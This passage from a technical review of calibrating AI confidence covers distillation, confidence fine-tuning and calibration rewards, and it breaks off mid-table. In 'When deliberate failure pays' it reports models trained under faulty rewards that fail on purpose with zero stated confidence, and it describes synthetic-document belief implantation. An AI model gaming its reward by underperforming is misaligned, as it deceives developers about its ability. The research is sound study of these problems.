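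*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of both teacher and student models. The researchers distilled four image classifiers into a small network, with and without mixup, a technique that blends two training images into one. Both teacher and student received the blended images, although the teacher had never been trained on any. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the student's loss used no true labels.

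| Teacher | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE, no mixup | Student's ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| ResNet152V2 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.036 |

ResNet152V2 was the most overconfident teacher. Without mixup, its student had nearly the same calibration error. With mixup, the student was better calibrated than the teacher because its accuracy was higher, at 84.1% against 82.6%, while its average confidence was almost the same, at 88.9% against 88.7%.

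ConvNeXt-Tiny was underconfident, and so were its students. Mixup made the underconfidence slightly worse. On ImageNet, where true labels had a small weight in the loss, three of the four students were better calibrated than their teachers. The fourth was more accurate than its teacher, but its ECE rose from 0.152 to 0.194.

*Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, Krishna and Mishra, 2023) describes an earlier method that gives true labels a larger role. The teacher trains only on ordinary images, while the student also trains on altered images with true labels. The method divides the distillation term by the number of classes, which gives the labels more influence. In all six pairings on CIFAR-100, the student had a lower ECE than its teacher.

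These findings are consistent. The distillation term is lowest when the student matches the teacher, so a student that matches it exactly on the relevant inputs also copies its errors. Adding true labels changes the target, while augmentation such as mixup changes the inputs on which the student is trained to match the teacher and may improve the student's accuracy.

A student with limited capacity may be unable to copy the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives 0.98 to claims that are true 70% of the time and 0.02 to an equal number that are true 30% of the time. A student that can't tell the two groups apart learns the average, 0.50, for both. This is calibrated, because half the claims are true, but less informative. If the teacher had given 0.98 to the first group and 0.80 to the second, the student would learn 0.89 and still be overconfident.

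### When a calibrated teacher is not enough

The teacher, ConvNeXt-Large, was almost perfectly calibrated, but its student trained without mixup had an ECE of 0.040. The student's accuracy was more than nine percentage points below the teacher's, but its average confidence was less than six points lower. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), also describes a large teacher whose calibration did not carry over to a small student. One likely cause is that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on training examples, which the teacher has often already seen and may be more confident about than new ones.

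A teacher model's probabilities are also unsuitable targets when they describe its own chance of success. Unlike the chance of rain, that chance depends on which model is answering. If the teacher solves 90% of a group of problems and the student solves only 60%, the teacher's calibrated 0.9 is too high for the student.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define a calibration-transfer gap for agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps and use tools. Let $h$ be the history of a run so far, and let $\hat R(h)$ estimate the probability that the run will succeed. The estimator is calibrated on the teacher's runs. With $Y=1$ for success and $Y=0$ for failure, the gap on the student's runs is

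$$\Delta=\sup_c\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}\bigl[Y\mid\hat R(h)=c\bigr]-c\,\Bigr|$$

This is the largest difference between an estimate $c$ and the student's success rate at that estimate. If the student succeeds in 55% of the runs with an estimate of 0.8, the gap is at least 0.25.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why the gap can grow. The student is weaker, so it may fail from a position where the teacher could have recovered. It also reaches different positions, because small departures from the teacher's behaviour accumulate. If a student departs from the teacher's choice at 5% of steps, only about 36% of its runs still follow the teacher after 20 steps.

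On-policy distillation might reduce the second problem, because the student trains on its own text or actions, with the teacher's probabilities as targets. It is unknown whether this shrinks the gap. Lin and colleagues found no study that measured the calibration of predicted success on a student agent's own complete runs.

### Distilled language models

Most measurements of inherited calibration come from image classifiers. The evidence on language models is thinner, and the studies measure different kinds of confidence.

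*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the most direct measurement of next-token probabilities. Its teacher models, in seven sizes, were well calibrated on ordinary text, with an expected calibration error between 0.4% and 0.6%. Students with 198 million parameters trained on the teacher's full probabilities were also well calibrated against the actual next tokens. Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were overconfident, and training them on more text made their calibration worse.

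Developers who save only the teacher's top choice to reduce storage lose the teacher's calibration, because the top choice doesn't include the probability the teacher assigned to it.

Teachers are less reliable on reasoning problems. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B as a teacher for multiple-choice questions. They compared ordinary distillation with distillation from a probe, a small network trained on the teacher's internal numbers and the true answers. On algebra word problems, the teacher chose the right answer 45% of the time and the probe 52%.

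Students trained on the probe's probabilities were more accurate than students trained on the teacher's own, especially when training data were scarce, though they were not necessarily better calibrated. Training the probe on true answers had corrected some of the teacher's errors before distillation began.

Some students do better than their teachers here too. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used Bayesian teachers, which average many predictions, for text classification. The students came close to their teachers in accuracy and calibration and sometimes beat them. Copying alone can't explain the better results, since a perfect copy would only match its teacher.

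Comparisons of expected calibration error (ECE) between distilled language models need care. In *Distilling What Matters* (2026), students based on GPT-2, a small model, predicted the exact next token 43% to 47% of the time under every training method, so differences in ECE mainly reflected how confident each student was. The paper also proves that its method moves the student's uncertainty towards the teacher's, which is not necessarily correct.

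*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies stated confidence in on-policy distillation. The teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains help such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer and a confidence, and the teacher supplies target probabilities for every token, including the tokens that state the confidence. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher has good reason to put nearly all its probability on confidence values close to 1.0. The student learns to write those values even though it doesn't have the solution.

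The curator's satellite image did no harm in the earlier case because it sometimes counted against rain, and the credences averaged out correctly. A worked solution nearly always raises the chance of success, so the average credence is too high for a student without the solution.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a correction. The student answers each training question several times without help, and its share of correct answers replaces the confidence in the training text and in the teacher's prompt. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

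| Task and training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 |
| Science, ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 |
| Science, corrected confidence | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 |
| Tool use, before distillation | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 |
| Tool use, ordinary distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 |
| Tool use, corrected confidence | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 |

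Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse, but in their figures accuracy rose more than confidence did, so the gap between them shrank. On the tool-use task, the ranking of answers by confidence clearly got worse. The share of pairs in which the correct answer had strictly higher confidence than the wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because the distilled model gave nearly every answer the same confidence.

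The correction raised that share to 55.5%. It also brought average confidence on tool use within one percentage point of accuracy, but the ECE was still 0.228, so the model was too confident in some answers and not confident enough in others. On the science questions, the correction went too far and left the model underconfident by almost 12 points.

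## Fine-tuning a language model to state its confidence

Most of the targets so far shape a model's softmax probabilities, which chatbot users rarely see. They read statements such as "I'm about 80% sure" instead. A developer can try to make these statements accurate by fine-tuning the model on answers followed by a confidence level.

### Confidence in the wording and confidence in the claim

Multiplying a language model's softmax probabilities along an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which can be far from the model's confidence in the claim. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it has these probabilities of giving each answer:

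| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.30 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.24 |
| "Sydney" | 0.06 |

The model names Canberra 94% of the time, but that probability is split among paraphrases, so the most likely wording has a probability of only 0.40. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that a developer can sometimes add up the probabilities of the paraphrases, but a complex claim has too many to list. Even the sum only measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which can be high when the answer is wrong.

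One way to avoid the paraphrase problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and take the softmax probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. This requires access to the model's probabilities, whereas anyone who can prompt the model can ask it to state its confidence.

It is unclear whether stated confidence or token probabilities are more reliable before special training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidences cluster on a few values and separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stated confidence can be the better of the two in models tuned to follow instructions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap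 in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal numbers, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence. If that is right, fine-tuning may only need to connect what a model writes to information it already has.

### Whose uncertainty belongs in the target

Lin and colleagues argue that a model should be calibrated about its own uncertainty instead of copying the confidence of a human curator. They studied OpenAI's GPT-3, which was much worse than people at arithmetic. A curator can be almost certain that 2 × 3 × 7 is 42, so training GPT-3 to copy the curator's confidence on such problems would have made it overconfident. Copying people's confidence on a computer security quiz would have made it underconfident, because it did better than most people there.

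A curator's credence, like a teacher's estimate of its own success, can be accurate and still be the wrong target. A curator who is perfectly calibrated about her own answers may write 0.7 next to a type of question that the model gets right 95% of the time, or 30%. To find the correct target, a developer has to check the model's own answers, and check them again after any training that changes the model's accuracy.

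### GPT-3 and arithmetic

Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to show that a model could state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They used the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and how the numbers were written.

For each training sub-task, GPT-3 answered 100 random questions, and its share of correct answers became the confidence label for all 100. If it got 59 right, every example from that sub-task was labeled 59%, including the 41 with wrong answers. This gave about 10,000 examples, all based on addition or subtraction.

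They then tested the fine-tuned model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training sub-tasks but 65% on the questions with several correct answers, so the model had to state higher confidence on those questions than in training to be well calibrated. The table compares its stated confidence with three alternatives. Calibration error is ECE computed with the same number of answers in every bin.

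| Source of confidence | Brier score, several answers | Calibration error, several answers | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
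| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best on questions with several answers. On multiplication and division, it had the worst calibration of the four and a Brier score no better than a constant prediction's. Lin and colleagues say that it generalised reasonably well to both sets, but this overstates how well it did on multiplication and division.

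GPT-3 appears to have already had some of the relevant information before fine-tuning. With 50 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it did nearly as well as it did after fine-tuning on the full training set. A simple statistical model based on the number of digits and the type of operation did worse than the fine-tuned GPT-3 on both test sets.

The labels were crude because every question in a sub-task got the same one. Lin and colleagues note that 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. A model that fits these labels perfectly states the same confidence for every question in a sub-task, like a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

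### Measuring accuracy on each question

Confidence-supervised fine-tuning replaces the accuracy on a group of questions with the accuracy on each one. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had a model answer each training question ten times, with its reasoning written out. If seven answers matched the known solution, the label for that question was 70. After the model had written an answer, a further prompt asked how confident it was, and training pushed it to write the label:

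$$L=-\sum_{t\in T_c}\ln \pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\pi$ is the model's probability. The set $T_c$ contains only the positions of the confidence statement, so the loss doesn't directly reward any particular reasoning or answer.

The training set had about 750 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The researchers tested two small models on other GSM8K questions, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). The table shows each result before and after training.

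| Test | Model | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.255 → 0.145 | 0.51 → 0.81 | 68.7% → 71.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.292 → 0.229 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 67.9% → 69.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.480 → 0.306 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 41.2% → 56.6% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.298 → 0.263 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 55.0% → 56.4% |
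| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.274 → 0.185 | 0.54 → 0.73 | 65.4% → 69.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.268 → 0.258 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 52.1% → 56.8% |

Before training, Llama's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The improvement from training partly carried over to both unfamiliar tests. On MATH-500, both trained models still had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50% confidence.

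Accuracy also rose, which is surprising because the loss covered only the confidence statement. After training, the Llama model wrote longer answers, and it checked its own work in about 20% of those on GSM8K, up from under 1.5%.

Jang and colleagues also trained Llama on random confidence labels. Its ECE on GSM8K was then roughly 0.11, about 0.05 higher than with the real labels but still only about half of the untrained model's 0.207. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore didn't depend on the labels being right for each question. Lowering a confidence that is nearly always close to 100% probably reduces ECE somewhat by itself.

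Every answer the model gives to a question gets the same confidence label. If the model gets seven out of ten attempts right, the three wrong attempts are also labeled 70. That is the correct number for someone who knows only the question, but it gives the model no reason to look for mistakes in the answer it has just written. Consistent with this, the trained Llama model had similar reliability curves whether it stated its confidence before or after reasoning.

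### Why copying numbers can go wrong

When a model is trained to write its confidence as text, "70" and "80" are different tokens, so the model learns how often each one appears instead of averaging them. Training the model's softmax probabilities on soft targets avoids this flaw because the targets average out.

The curator with the satellite image writes 0.95 on two thirds of the rain mornings and 0.2 on the rest, and these credences are calibrated. A language model given only the barometer reading and fine-tuned to write the curator's number learns to put two thirds of its probability on "95" and one third on "20". If it always writes its most likely number, its stated confidence will be miscalibrated, because it will say 95% every time even though it rains on only 70% of those mornings.

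Labels based on ten attempts per question vary by chance, but for questions with a true accuracy of 70%, the most common label is still 70. When questions that look alike to the model have very different labels, the most common label can be far from the average. One remedy is to average the numbers the model might state, weighted by the probability it gives each one. Lin and colleagues did this with the five most likely tokens when they gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt.

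### A Brier score for written numbers

ConfTuner solves the problem in the loss itself and needs no confidence labels. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question once and then state a confidence from 0 to 100. At the point where it would write the number, they take the model's probability $q_i$ for each possible number $i$, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1. They check whether the answer was right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$) and compute

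$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y-\frac iN\right)^2$$

with $N=100$. This "tokenised Brier score" is the Brier score that the model can expect if it picks its confidence at random according to $q$.

If the model is right with probability $p$ on such questions, the earlier decomposition of the Brier score gives an expected loss of

$$\sum_i q_i\left(\frac iN-p\right)^2+p(1-p)$$

The sum is a weighted average of squared distances, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the number closest to $p$. With $p=0.7$, a model that always writes 70 has an expected loss of 0.210. A model that writes 95 with probability 2/3 and 20 with probability 1/3 has an expected loss of 0.335, even though its average answer is also 70.

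The loss lets ConfTuner learn directly from outcomes. If a developer instead used ordinary text training, with "100%" written after each right answer and "0%" after each wrong one, a model that was right 70% of the time would learn that "100%" was the most likely number.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The next table gives the ECE of stated confidence before and after training.

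| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

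Only HotpotQA appeared in training. The average AUC over the five tests also rose for all three models, for example from 0.59 to 0.67 for Llama. Qwen had the weakest results, and its ECE after training was still 0.421 on new HotpotQA questions. The proof shows where the loss is lowest, but does not guarantee that training reaches that point.

Calibration depended on the choice of training questions. Training Llama on GSM8K instead improved its ECE on mathematics to 0.075, but its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231. Accuracy changed little in most cases, though on StrategyQA it fell from 71% to 67% for Llama and from 68% to 62% for Ministral.

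The training carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Llama was trained to write percentages, but when the prompt asked for "high", "medium" or "low", its average AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model. It could also express doubt in free text, with phrases such as "I'm fairly certain". When GPT-4o converted these phrases into percentages, the average ECE was 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the untrained model's phrases and 0.108 for the trained model's own percentages.

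Because the loss uses the outcome of one particular answer, it can reward the model for detecting mistakes in that answer. Llama's average ECE was 0.108 when it answered first and 0.177 when it stated its confidence first. The order made little difference in confidence-supervised fine-tuning, but that study used different models and questions.

ConfTuner's training seems to have mainly put the model's confidence on the right scale. The untrained Llama's probability of "True" already ranked answers about as well, with an average AUC of 0.669 against ConfTuner's 0.674, but its ECE was 0.343 against 0.108. A correction fitted to observed outcomes, such as temperature scaling, might have given the probability of "True" much of the same improvement, but the comparison didn't apply one.

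Li and colleagues also trained Llama to predict whether GPT-4o's answers were right. Llama's predictions had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. The same method can therefore train a model to assess its own reliability or another model's, depending on whose answers are marked right or wrong in the training data.

Developers can also combine supervised training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to the confidence it states. The reward can only affect confidence levels the model writes, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* first uses supervised fine-tuning to improve the range of confidence levels the model produces.

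### Sampling from a stated distribution

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) use a method called Calibration Fine-Tuning to teach models to produce random outputs with given frequencies. They explicitly distinguish this from calibrating a model's uncertainty about facts. If a prompt asks for "rain" with a probability of 70% and "dry" otherwise, a model calibrated in their sense writes "rain" in about seven of ten separate runs. Someone who reads one of those answers sees only "rain", with no sign of doubt.

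The method is still useful here because the targets are exactly right, which allows a clean comparison of soft and hard targets. Each training prompt asks for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given centre and width. The soft targets for each successive token are calculated from the possible outputs and their probabilities. Suppose the possible outputs are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from these targets.

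The hard version draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them as ordinary text. Both losses train the model toward the same predictions, since only the average target matters.

Baldelli and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, training them on 24 types of distribution and keeping 12 others for testing. Soft and hard targets both reduced the typical distance between the model's samples and the requested distribution by a median factor of two to four. The main experiments used 189 training updates for soft targets and 1,988 for hard ones, because each hard example contains only one draw. When the number of updates was equal, the results were statistically indistinguishable.

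The training also made the models' answers more varied on prompts for a random item, such as a city. Qwen3-14B gave distinct answers in 11% of repeated runs before training, 49% after soft training and 36% after hard training. Variety increased for eight of the 12 models. The clearest drawback was a substantial fall in scores on a short version of GSM8K, a mathematics test, perhaps because the models had been trained to give short answers without reasoning. None of these tests had the models state how sure they were of a factual answer, so the results are not evidence that the method improves stated confidence.

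### How ordinary fine-tuning changes confidence

Most fine-tuning teaches a task and has no confidence target, but it can still change how useful a model's confidence is. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined six models before and after fine-tuning on translation, question answering or mathematics. It used 12 confidence scores, some based on token probabilities and others on how much a model's outputs vary between runs, but did not include stated confidence.

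The study calls its measure calibration, but it is closer to AUC because it records how well a score ranks good outputs above bad ones. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, 112 got worse after fine-tuning and 104 got better. The change was statistically significant in 43 of those that got worse and 47 of those that got better. Fine-tuning thus did not consistently improve or worsen the scores, and a developer could not have predicted the change from the original model.

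After fine-tuning, scores based on token probabilities tended to rise whether or not the output had improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, confidence rose while quality fell for about half of the test answers. In one example, a model correctly said before fine-tuning that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a score of 0.39. Afterward, it said that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with a score of 0.70.

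This may be because fine-tuning raises the probability of text that resembles the training data. On two of the three tasks, confidence was higher for answers to questions closer to the training data, though the association was small. Scores based on variation between runs were more often wrong in the opposite direction, with confidence falling as quality rose.

These shifts can make the scores less useful in practice. When the researchers used the scores to pick out correct answers to questions about common misconceptions, 35 of 72 combinations did worse after fine-tuning. A developer who has calibrated a model therefore needs to retest its confidence after training it for a new task.

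### Doubt written into documents

A curator could also express doubt in prose, for example by adding a note to a training document that its main claim may be wrong. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested an extreme version of this, a warning that the document is false.

Their main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as a false report about a recent event, while others were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Without warnings, the model usually came to treat the plausible claims as true and used them in related tasks.

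The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document. The short version described the text as synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false, and a longer one also identified the false parts. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Making the warning more conspicuous, by calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't help. The model could recognise the documents as false when asked, but it still learned their content during training.

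Warnings in training conversations followed the same pattern. The researchers did prevent belief by training the model on conversations with an instruction stating that the facts were false and that the model had to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer affirmed the claims. The same instruction in documents weakened belief but did not prevent it for every type of claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations taught the model to play a role and so left its ordinary answers unchanged.

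## Rewards that score stated confidence against outcomes

A developer can train a model without a curator's credences by having it answer a question and state its confidence, then checking whether the answer was right. ConfTuner did this with a loss on the confidence number alone. Other methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. A program then compares the answer with a known solution and returns a numerical reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

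The reward applies to the whole response, so it shapes the answer as well as the confidence. This creates a problem that weather forecasting doesn't have, because the model can affect the outcome it is predicting by giving a wrong answer.

### Why a right/wrong reward favours guessing

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this reward, whatever the model believes, because some answer always has a chance above zero of being right.

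Their paper is mainly about tests, which affect development in the same way because developers choose models and methods that score well on them. Only one of the ten influential tests they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which declined to answer many questions and made far fewer errors.

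A penalty for wrong answers can discourage guessing at low confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high and it is unsure.

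They tried this on four leading models of the time, with a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers twice, compares the two answers and declines to answer if they disagree. The table shows each model's score with and without this method.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty mentioned | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
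| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method looks harmful when models are scored on accuracy, but helpful when wrong answers are penalized. This was true even when the question didn't include the penalty. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question.

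A right/wrong reward also ignores stated confidence. The model earns the same whether it writes 50% or 100%.

### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues add a Brier score to the reward and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

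At a confidence of 0.7, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one earns −0.49. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals $p$, and $p^2$ grows with $p$. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true chance of being right.

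Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. To vary the model's uncertainty, they removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared RLCR with the ordinary right/wrong reward, and with a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
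|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was less than one percentage point less accurate than the right/wrong reward, and it nearly removed the calibration error. On unfamiliar tests it was the best calibrated of the four, but its ECE of 0.21 is still large. The right/wrong reward made calibration worse on those tests. It lowered the ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose while the model kept stating a confidence of 90% or more almost every time.

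That habit can look like good calibration. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the model trained on the right/wrong reward got a low ECE simply by always reporting near-certainty.

The RLCR model's confidence was only moderately informative. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while always stating 62% would have scored about 0.24. Its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model trained with the right/wrong reward. When the RLCR model gave different answers to the same question in repeated runs, its confidence levels for those answers added up to roughly 1 on HotpotQA, as they should, but to more than 1 on other tests.

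On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The second model did equally well on ECE and had a higher AUC (0.78 against 0.67). Results also varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B ended with an ECE of 0.09, but Qwen3-8B's ECE fell only to 0.23, from 0.36 under the right/wrong reward.

RLCR has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence, but most of the benefit comes from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long. The model trained on the right/wrong reward had an ECE of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to write such an analysis.

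### When deliberate failure pays

If a developer doubles the Brier penalty to put more weight on calibration, a model can earn more reward by answering wrong on purpose. For a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right, an attempt with an honest confidence of 0.3 earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, because the model predicted its failure perfectly. With the single penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average, which is more than the deliberately wrong answer earns.

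The next table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under several reward functions. Deliberately failing while stating a confidence of 0 earns 0 under all of them.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
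| Correctness minus logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Minus Brier score, nothing for correctness | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

With the doubled penalty, a model gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose than by trying to answer correctly when its chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. If correctness earns no reward, failing on purpose is better than any attempt that isn't certain to succeed.

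Damani and colleagues prove the general condition. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus $\lambda$ and the developer subtracts a proper scoring rule $S(q,y)$. When the model is honest, a slightly better chance of being right changes its average reward at the rate

$$\lambda-\bigl[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong at confidence $p$. It is positive at low confidence because the score penalizes low confidence more when the answer is right. The bonus must be at least as large as this term at every $p$. For the Brier score, the term is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

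One test of this used a guessing game that has five possible outcomes with unknown probabilities. The model sees up to five past draws and predicts the next one, but it can also give an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic score, it soon gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, which resulted in perfect calibration but zero accuracy. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

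On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse, and it reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07. A Brier reward that gave no credit for correctness did collapse, even though training started from a model that already answered well. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When training was restricted to the analysis and the confidence statement, so that the reward couldn't alter the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08.

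### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, allow the bonus for a right answer to depend on the stated confidence. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They prove that a smooth reward favours both honesty and effort, or at least never works against them, exactly when three conditions hold:

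- $c\,f'(c)=-(1-c)\,g'(c)$, so that for an answer with a chance $c$ of being right, the expected gain from claiming slightly more equals the expected loss.
- $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases.
- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The faulty rewards fail the third condition. Near a confidence of 0, the doubled Brier penalty gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The single penalty gives 0 for both, so it barely passes. The plain right/wrong reward also passes, but only in the weak sense, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

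Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed paragraphs. These are the accuracies by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
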